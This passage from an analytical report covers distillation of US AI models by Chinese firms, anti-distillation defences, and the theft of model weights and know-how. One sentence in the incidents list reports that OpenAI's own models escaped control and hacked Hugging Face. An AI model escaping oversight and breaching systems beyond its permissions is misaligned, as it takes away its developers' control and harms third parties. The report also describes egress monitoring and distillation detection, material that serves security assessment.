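The US government adopted the companies' complaint in stages. A White House memo in April accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based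 Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

The agencies named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy. They also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

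#### How good the evidence is

Anthropic said it had attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to individual researchers. A provider is well placed to collect such evidence, but Anthropic's announcement only describes it, so outsiders cannot check it.

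The September advisory is more detailed, but some of its details can't be right. It lists the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train two of its own, R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. These errors don't undermine the general accusation, which several companies made independently, but the advisory is not reliable evidence of which models were used to train which others.

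Chinese officials deny the accusations. Uren reports that the embassy in Washington called the White House's version "pure slander", and an embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six firms answered The Next Web's requests for comment. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is widespread in both countries.

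Both sides largely accept the ministry's second point. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use on their own models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, has praised it as vital to open innovation when it isn't covert. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quote a former research head at the AI company SenseTime who makes the same point. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that the similarity between that training and distillation amused many readers of Anthropic's February announcement.

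Companies use AI models for many purposes besides distillation, so if a provider counts everything that a company accused of distillation sends, the total will include some ordinary use. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software. Those exchanges may have made MiniMax's engineers faster without teaching its model anything. The total will also exclude any campaign that the provider did not detect.

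### How much capability transfers

Outsiders can't see what the accused companies did with the answers, so they can't tell from the campaigns how much the student models learned. Controlled experiments are more informative.

In 2023, several small teams released models that they had trained on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and that seemed nearly as good. To test whether they were, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). The imitations picked up ChatGPT's style, and crowd workers rated them as competitive with it. On standard tests, however, they closed little or none of the gap in accuracy, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

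This makes sense because style appears in every answer, so a student model trains on it thousands of times, while a given fact may never appear. The team concluded that imitators would need either an unwieldy amount of data or a better starting model, and recommended developing the better model.

Two years later, the results were very different. Developers had begun to sell reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares two copies of an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek improved one copy by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher, and trained the other on R1's answers.

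If $B$ is the score the student reaches without the teacher, $D$ its score after distillation, and $T$ the teacher's score, then the share of the gap that distillation closes is

$$\frac{D - B}{T - B}$$

| Test | Without the teacher ($B$) | Distilled ($D$) | R1 ($T$) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
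| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The student model scored higher with distillation than on its own on all three tests, by a wide margin in mathematics and programming. These tests have right and wrong answers, so a confident style can't explain the improvement. The gain was smallest in science, possibly because those questions depend more on knowledge that worked solutions to other problems don't supply.

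A second experiment needed far less data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and trained a similar 32-billion-weight model on a Google model's worked solutions to them. Its score on the same mathematics competition rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 17, partly because of a technique that lengthened the model's reasoning. Training on the whole pool brought no substantial further gain.

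The 2023 and 2025 results can be reconciled by differences in the training data and the student models. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation worked on tasks the data covered heavily, and the later experiments supplied a great deal of data about mathematics and programming. They also used much stronger students. An open model with 32 billion weights in 2025 had already learned most of the mathematics it needed, and a modest number of examples could teach it to apply that mathematics in long, step-by-step solutions. Weaker students benefit less from such examples. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion weights did not consistently benefit from long worked solutions and often learned more from short ones. A well-resourced rival will have a strong student, so the later experiments are the better guide.

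DeepSeek's results are still an imperfect guide to what a rival would gain. DeepSeek was copying its own model and had that model's complete reasoning, which many developers now hide from customers. Its student was also about a twentieth of the teacher's size. A leading company would train a much larger student with abilities already close to the teacher's. That student might close a larger share of the gap, but the gap would be smaller, so the improvement could still be only a few points.

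#### The White House's view

The White House memo from April cast doubt on the quality of the copies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios described models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, but said companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' integrity and reliability.

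The suggestion that the copies are worse than they appear fits the 2023 study, in which crowd workers failed to notice what the imitations lacked, but it only partly fits the 2025 experiments. The distilled models fell short of R1 on every test in the table, but they were a real improvement on what the same student achieved without a teacher. Kratsios's warning about reliability is also partly a forecast that developers will get better at detecting and countering distillation, and it doesn't measure how well existing copies perform.

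Anthropic worries about a different shortcoming, that a student model may acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Refusals are easy to leave out of the training data. A copy that scores ten points lower than the original but refuses nothing may pose a greater risk of misuse.

### Size, cost and gain

The agencies behind the September advisory inferred from the "sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" that distillation is the "critical core" of the firms' development. The experiments give little support for inferring importance from volume. Muennighoff and colleagues got most of the available benefit from 1,000 well-chosen examples, and Anthropic describes the traffic it detected as highly repetitive. Ten million near-duplicates may teach a student model less than ten thousand varied problems. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges in Anthropic's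 February total, but it may have gained a larger share of the benefit.

#### A worked example

A campaign's volume does at least allow a rough estimate of its price. Suppose that each of 16 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens of output, and that the provider charged $15 per million output tokens:

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 5{,}000 = 80 \text{ billion tokens}$$

$$80{,}000 \text{ million tokens} \times \$15 \text{ per million} = \$1.2 \text{ million}$$

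The number of tokens per exchange is the most uncertain assumption. A short answer may have a few hundred, while an agent working through a programming task can produce tens of thousands.

| Output tokens per exchange | Total output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion tokens | $120,000 |
| 5,000 | 80 billion tokens | $1.2 million |
| 50,000 | 800 billion tokens | $12 million |

The advisory's phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" is too vague to show which row is closest.

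Even if the assumptions are right, the bill covers only the teacher's output. Providers also charge for input text, which can be longer than the answer when a model works on a large codebase. At an illustrative 20,000 input tokens per exchange and $3 per million tokens, input would add $960,000. Resellers may add a margin, although the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the firms saved money by sharing subscriptions bought in bulk. The rival must also pay for staff to design the prompts and discard bad answers, and for computing power to train the student. If it collects tasks for reinforcement learning, the student may attempt each one many times, and computing for those attempts could cost more than the teacher's answers.

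The largest omission from the $1.2 million is the cost of training the student model. The 2025 experiments began with a capable model that somebody had already paid to train, and so does any rival that wants to get close to the frontier. The $1.2 million is about 1.5 percent of the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4, but because of this omission, the comparison does not show that distillation is 65 times cheaper than training a model.

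The same arithmetic helps assess the dispute over DeepSeek's costs. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The agencies call this figure misleading because it also omits the true cost of distilled data. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, the 150,000 Claude exchanges that Anthropic detected would have cost about $11,000, or 0.2 percent of the published figure. Unless DeepSeek collected far more data from other providers, as it may have, the omission is significant only if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself.

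#### Estimating the gain

A company that pays for millions of answers over several months presumably finds them useful. But if the answers cost about a million dollars, a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model would buy them for even a small improvement. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that the answers help, but weak evidence that they help a lot.

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it offers no measurement. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the companies, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. To measure it properly, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. Only the accused companies could do that, and they have little reason to publish the result.

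Outsiders can look at how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but many things affect the lag. Just Security puts it at about seven months on average since 2023, and DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind. One would expect some lag if the companies depended on distillation, since they can't learn from a model until its developer releases it. A shortage of chips would also cause a lag. Uren writes that DeepSeek delayed V4 significantly after failing to train it on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

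Interruptions in access to a teacher model may be more informative. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to its Mythos and Fable models worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted them. If losing access to a teacher consistently slowed the accused companies more than others with similar computing power, that would be good evidence that distillation mattered to them. A single interruption would prove little, because a company can switch to other teachers or use answers it has already collected.

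A small gain might also grow over time. A company that improves its model's programming ability can use that model to develop the next one, although it can do the same with abilities it developed independently. CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

For now, the experiments are the best starting point for an estimate. Suppose a rival's model would solve 50 percent of a private set of programming tasks without outside help, and the original solves 70 percent. If distillation closed 43 to 78 percent of the gap, as it did in DeepSeek's experiment, the rival's model would solve about 59 to 66 percent. The real range is wider, because the student, the teacher and the available data would all differ from those in the experiment. An assessor might lower the estimate if the provider hides the model's reasoning,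 and raise it if the tasks are easy to check automatically, since the rival could then discard the teacher's mistakes.

The baseline should be what the rival could have achieved without the teacher. If an assessor instead uses the rival's previous model, all the progress the rival has made since then will look like the result of distillation.

On this evidence, a company with a strong model of its own is very likely to make worthwhile gains on tasks with checkable answers, and it would not need a technical breakthrough to do so. It is much less likely to match the original model on every kind of task through distillation alone.

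### Defences as a cost to the rival

A provider can't stop distillation completely without ceasing to sell answers, so it makes sense to ask how much a defence adds to the rival's costs. If the rival pays for every answer and the defence makes a share $d$ of them useless, the cost of each usable answer rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - d}$$

Spoiling half the answers would raise the cost in the example from $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which a large company would barely notice. Spoiling 90 percent would raise it to $12 million, and 99 percent to $120 million. A defence that only raises the price must therefore spoil nearly all the answers to deter a rich rival. Delay may matter more, since a rival that gets its data six months late is learning from an older model.

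#### Detecting the traffic

Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts, such as a large volume of similar requests about one valuable ability. Individual accounts may reveal very little. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days and averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a programmer could easily reach in normal use. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on some types of account and shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers, which helps when a rival spreads its requests among several of them.

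Banning accounts has limited effect because the operators replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. A ban mainly causes them inconvenience and the loss of some accounts, and they keep the answers they have already collected.

Detection also produces false alarms, and because distillers make up only a small fraction of customers, even an accurate detector may flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers' accounts but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 22,500 accounts correctly and 99,750 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts would belong to a distiller. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about 69 percent, but the detector would still flag nearly 10,000 innocent customers.

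#### Altering the answers

False alarms matter even more if the provider secretly gives suspects worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. A rival may not notice, and might pay for training that makes its model worse. A rival that suspects the answers have been altered has to spend time and money checking everything it collects.

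The Next Web objects that every false positive gives an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer has no way to know. A customer whose account is blocked can complain, but one who receives subtly wrong code may use it. A provider should therefore be much surer that a customer is copying its model before altering answers than before asking for identification. The agencies also report that the accused firms already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such alterations, which limits the damage an alteration can do unnoticed.

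A developer could also change every answer slightly, in ways that hinder the training of a student model but make little difference to a reader. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that makes the teacher model more likely to choose tokens that reduce the training value of its worked solutions, while keeping its final answers mostly correct. In the experiments, student models learned less from the altered text than from text that ordinary random sampling had made equally inaccurate. The method still made the teacher's answers somewhat less accurate, which would affect honest customers too. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this general kind that would not degrade its service, but gives no results.

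#### Hiding the reasoning

Worked solutions were the main teaching material in the 2025 experiments, so a provider can make distillation less effective by showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. This affects every distiller, detected or not, and customers who only want the answer lose little, but it makes the model's conclusions harder for honest users to check. The protection also depends on the reasoning staying hidden, and *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in an OpenAI system that exposed hidden reasoning. Even if the reasoning stayed hidden, a rival could still train on final answers, use the teacher to grade its student's work, or collect good problems for the student to solve.

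#### Costs that a provider cannot impose

Just Security regards all of these measures as triage, because a company that succeeds in distilling a model faces almost no consequences. It proposes that the US government restrict exports to the companies responsible, then impose financial sanctions if they persist. Distillation could then cost a rival far more than the price of the answers, but only if the government could identify the right company and was willing to risk retaliation, such as Chinese restrictions on exports of critical minerals.

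In April the White House announced measures against distillation, mainly sharing information and coordinating defences. Uren doubts they will stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and thinks limits on chip exports are more effective. Anthropic likewise argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. Chip limits would make it more expensive to build and train a student good enough to benefit from the teacher's answers, though they would do little to raise the price of the answers themselves.

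## Judging whether the weights can be stolen

A thief who takes the weight files has the original model, whereas a rival who uses distillation gets a separate and usually somewhat worse one. The chance of theft depends less on the model than on how well the company guards these very large files, so an assessor needs evidence about methods of attack, past cases and the company's defences.

### Nine kinds of attack

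In 2024, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere. RAND sorted them into nine categories, each of which defeats a different defence.

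| Category | What the attacker defeats |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Limits on which software may run on the company's machines |
| Compromising existing credentials | The secrecy of passwords and other proofs of identity |
| Undermining the access control system | The system that checks those proofs |
| Bypassing the main security system | Nothing directly; the attacker finds a way in that the system doesn't cover |
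| AI-specific attacks | Machine-learning software, or the privacy of the model behind its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | The isolation of networks and the privacy of communications |
| Unauthorised physical access | Buildings, locks and hardware |
| Supply chain attacks | Trust in outside suppliers of software, equipment and services |
| Human intelligence | The loyalty and discretion of staff |

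The AI-specific category includes parameter extraction and distillation, so the map covers all three routes to a copy.

A company with excellent passwords is no safer from a bribed engineer, who already has a valid one. Suppose that a developer faces one serious attempt from each category, that the attempts are independent, and that good defences have cut the chance of success to 1 percent in eight categories. In the ninth, which the developer has neglected, the chance is 30 percent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

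$$1 - 0.99^8 \times 0.70 \approx 0.35$$

If the developer made the eight strong defences perfect, the total would fall only to 30 percent. Halving the risk in the neglected category instead would bring the total down to about 22 percent.

A thief usually has to get in, reach the weights and get them out, and having to succeed at all three stages lowers the odds of theft. If the chances of success at those stages were 50, 40 and 30 percent, the whole operation would succeed 6 percent of the time. One strong defence at a stage that many attacks share can therefore reduce the risk more than several defences that each stop a single method.

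Organisations that invest heavily in security can still suffer severe breaches. RAND's examples include Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies. In analysing state attackers, RAND mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to act against it at home.

### The public record

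The clearest case of leaked weights is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave copies to approved applicants from research, government and civil society. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that in March 2023 a user of the message board 4chan posted two sizes of the model for anyone to download. The larger had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nobody needed to break into Meta, because copies already existed outside it, and Meta could not recall the model once strangers were sharing it.

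In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of a model that was nearing GPT-4's performance. RAND cites both cases when it writes that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. But the news report it cites for the Mistral leak describes the model as open source. Neither case is evidence that anyone defeated the security around a model its developer meant to keep private.

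In the best-documented insider case, a Google software engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips, networking hardware and software that let Google's data centres train and run large models. Ding was setting up a company in China at the time, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

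In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

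The case is therefore weak evidence about what the Chinese government can do, but good evidence about insiders. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went on for about a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. RAND's experts disagreed about many methods of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

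Other cases rest on allegations or incomplete reports. xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, and said that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). A judge has since dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI more than once (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). Hackers also reportedly stole product secrets from OpenAI in 2023, but OpenAI had not confirmed the details (ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*).

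In 2026, several incidents came closer to the leading models without exposing their weights, as far as anyone has shown:

- In March, Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The same month, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the company had left information about a future model in an unsecured data store.
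- In April, a group used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which techyes.pages.dev relays, the group relied on one member's contract work and a guess about where the model was hosted. They could use the model but did not take it.
- In May, an attack that spread through shared software packages reached Mistral. A group of hackers then offered about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's internal source code for roughly $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved one developer's device and had not affected its main infrastructure.
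- In June, a report circulated that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House had not confirmed it when techyes.pages.dev covered the story, and it concerned use of the model, not possession of the weights.

An intruder could also be an AI model. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its own models escaped control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

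By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights.

### What the silence is worth

The lack of public reports of theft is not very reassuring, because many state attacks never become public. RAND writes that most intrusions by advanced groups, such as state hackers, last for years before anyone discovers them. A count of known cases will therefore underestimate the most capable attackers.

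An assessor can work out how much the silence should change an estimate. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the silence, that a theft has taken place, and let $v$ be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nobody has reported one, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-v)}{p(1-v) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20 percent. For an intelligence service, $v$ might be only 10 percent, and the silence lowers the estimate from 20 to about 18 percent. For a criminal gang looking for a buyer, $v$ might be 80 percent, and the estimate falls to about 5 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but the public cases support the contrast. The person who posted LLaMA and the hackers who took Mistral's code both announced what they had. Ding, who wanted to use the material privately, started copying documents almost two years before prosecutors indicted him in March 2024.

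The absence of reports is not evidence of a hidden theft, however. After the unauthorised use of Mythos in April, a security professional named Lindner told Fortune that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That is a reasonable worry about access to the model, but the group used a contractor's knowledge and a lucky guess about an address, neither of which would by itself have let them copy terabytes of files from a protected server.

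The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence against a hidden theft. A company that had Claude's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, so it would have little reason to collect millions of them through fraudulent accounts. MiniMax rushed to query a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that the company didn't have that model's weights. The inference is weaker for intelligence services, which might steal a model and never share it with companies.

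### Why weights are easier to guard than most secrets

A developer can keep weights on a small number of secured servers, whereas designs and methods are spread across laptops, documents and people's memories. Most staff and all customers need only the model's answers, so the developer can let them query it through an interface that does not expose the weights. RAND considers the architecture much harder to protect than the weights, because it is far smaller and many engineers have to know it.

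The greatest advantage is size. Two thousand pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, come to about 6 megabytes. A terabyte of weights is more than 160,000 times as large, and moving it takes time. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so over a connection that carries a billion bits per second it takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

At a million bits per second, the same transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table compares this with the transfer times for the same weights, rounded to take up a quarter of the space, and for 5 gigabytes of source code, the amount the hackers said they took from Mistral.

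| Connection speed | 1 terabyte of weights | Rounded to 250 gigabytes | 5 gigabytes of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 67 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 11 hours |

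At high transfer speeds, a thief could copy out the weights before anyone had read the first alert. At the lowest speed, security staff would have weeks to notice and stop the transfer, even if the thief had first rounded the weights to shrink the file. Limiting transfers to that speed barely protects source code, which a thief could copy out overnight.

#### Limiting outbound traffic

To use this advantage, Anthropic has introduced what it calls preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments where it keeps its weights. It also requires two people to authorise access to the weights and restricts which programs can run on staff computers. Two-person authorisation matters for the bandwidth limit too, since the limit would be worthless if one insider could lift it alone.

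A developer cannot set the limit on outgoing data as low as it would like, because a commercial model has to send answers to customers. Suppose a popular service sends out a terabyte of text a day, about as much data as the model's weights contain. That averages 93 megabits per second, and the limit has to be higher to handle busy periods. On its own, such a limit would delay a theft by about a day.

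In practice, a thief could not use the whole connection, because customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. If stolen data could make up at most 1 percent of normal traffic without anyone noticing, stealing a terabyte would take 100 days. At 0.1 percent, it would take nearly three years. Better monitoring can therefore delay a thief as much as a much slower connection would, without making customers wait. But the developer also needs to monitor the spare capacity it leaves for busy periods, or a thief could use it at quiet times.

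Counting bytes won't reveal a theft that keeps the total normal, so a developer may also want to check the model's answers. It can record the prompts, rerun a sample on a separate machine, and look for answers that the model would have been very unlikely to give. Untampered answers won't always match the rerun, because the software picks tokens partly at random and different machines round numbers slightly differently. Recording the random choices removes much of the mismatch they cause, but the developer still has to tolerate some discrepancies to avoid constant false alarms. The checks are also useless if the intruder controls the machine that runs them.

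How long a delay is enough depends on who the thief is. A delay may deter a rival company, which wants a current model. Against someone who wants the model for one terrible purpose, a delay helps only if somebody discovers the theft in that time.

Traffic limits also don't stop a thief from carrying storage devices out of the building, and they don't protect copies that the developer has already given to others. They would not have stopped the LLaMA leak. An assessor should therefore ask where every full copy of the weights is, including any at cloud providers and other partners, before giving much credit for a traffic limit on one copy.

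### How secure developers are now

In a May 2025 report on its stricter protections, the ASL-3 Standard, Anthropic said the security measures were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers and that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect. The company's policy for the standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes attacks by sophisticated or state-recruited insiders.

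In RAND's terms, that is roughly SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The match is inexact because RAND's OC3 includes insiders as well placed as a senior researcher, and Anthropic's policy might exclude some of them as too sophisticated. Critics have argued that Anthropic probably falls short of its own standard, and an Anthropic employee has disagreed. The dispute was partly about how to treat partner companies' staff who have physical access to the machines. Outsiders can't settle it without inspecting the defences.

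Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define levels of protection for know-how that build on RAND's levels for weights. They write that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures at the lower levels, and that a company could probably reach the third level while still resembling an ordinary business. The fourth and fifth levels would probably change how the company operates and might require government help.

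By RAND's definitions, a developer at SL3 that has not reached SL4 cannot be relied on to stop most standard operations by a leading intelligence service. If Anthropic's protections are at about the level it described, a serious attempt by such a service could realistically succeed, though nobody has confirmed that one has. The definitions don't give a probability, and the risk may differ for other developers or under any protections Anthropic has added since.

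Anthropic's mistakes in 2026 should affect such an estimate only slightly. They exposed product code and information about a future model, and a company can be careless with those while guarding its weights strictly. But neither exposure required a skilled attacker. An assessor who sees a good list of security measures should still ask who has tested them, and how recently.

### Know-how can leave where weights cannot

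Even if a developer protected its weight files perfectly, others could still obtain the knowledge of how to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined this risk in July 2026. They call such knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems more capable or efficient, including better ways to train a model, improve it after training, or run it at lower cost.

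With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most also apply to weights. Six are specific to insights, mainly because one person can communicate an insight to another. For example, someone could learn an idea by overhearing a phone call, but could not obtain a terabyte of weights that way. Participants in the study thought that attention, the central mechanism in modern language models and among the most valuable ideas in the field, was compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party.

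The experts were most concerned about human intelligence (spying through people). They also judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, because those methods depend more on staff mistakes or weak procedures than on the attacker's skill. A traffic limit does not help against any of this. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. This slows research, which depends partly on sharing ideas. At the highest security levels, a developer might have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think a company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second, if it judged the weights to be the more likely target.

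The potential loss is large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's improvements reduce the requirement to

$$2^{-12/8} \approx 0.35$$

or about a third of what it was. A rival that obtained a year's worth of unpublished methods might train an equally good model with a third of the computing power, and could use the methods again in its next model. The real gain would be smaller if the rival had already discovered some of them, or if they depended on hardware it did not have. Some insights stay exclusive for only a few weeks.

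An actor without the chips, data and engineers to train a frontier model still needs the weights. An actor with those resources could probably steal know-how more easily than weights, and know-how is most of what insiders and hackers are known to have taken from AI developers so far.

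## Collecting expert estimates and reading their disagreement

Too few cases are public to calculate how often attempts to copy a leading model succeed, so an assessor has to rely partly on specialists' judgement. Specialists disagree, sometimes about whether an attack is possible at all. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine their judgements. RAND carried out the fullest published elicitation on this subject for its 2024 report, rating 38 attack methods for each of the five operational capacities. An assessor needs to know how RAND arrived at those 190 scores to use them well.

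### From interviews to scores

The team interviewed 32 experts, according to its chapter on methods (the conclusion says 31).

| Background | Experts |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
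| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for the kind of company whose security was being assessed. They knew the systems best but also had an interest in how secure those systems appeared. The six government staff were the most likely to know about state operations that never became public. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that the national security experts came from several countries and that the panel included people who work on both attack and defence.

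RAND first asked the experts to rate feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. It then showed them tentative scores, asked what they would change, and revised the scores over several rounds. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could argue with each other in person and comment again.

The team based each published score on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions, rounded to a whole number, rather than a mathematical average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. It ignored any claim that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times.

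This was a sensible way to cover many methods with busy experts, but it makes the scores hard to check. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who said nothing about a score may have agreed with it or known nothing about the subject. The report doesn't give the number of people behind each score or the range of their answers. People who see a tentative number also tend to stay close to it when they give their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

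The rule about evidence probably raised scores more often than it lowered them, because one documented success is enough to rule out "impossible", while ruling out "easy" takes more than one failure, and spies seldom publicise their failures. It is also hard to judge from one documented success whether the chance of repeating it is 30 percent or 70 percent.

### What a score means

Each score stands for a 20-percentage-point range in the chance of success. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent.

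The terms of the question favour the attacker, who faces a weakly defended company and only has to get closer to the weights. However, if a method exists to defeat a particular defence, RAND assumed that the victim had that defence. Running code on a random employee's device, with no useful permissions, also would not count as success unless it brought the attacker closer to the weights.

The probability also combines several conditions. The victim must have the weakness, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. Suppose the chances of these are 80, 75 and 50 percent, each given the ones before:

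$$0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.30$$

That would score 2. If the weights became valuable enough to raise the chance that the attacker goes ahead to 90 percent, the product would be 54 percent and the score would be 3, even though nobody's skills or defences had changed.

The table gives RAND's scores for the two routes through the API and three other methods. Social engineering means tricking staff into giving up access. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from the physical effects of a computation, such as the electricity a chip uses.

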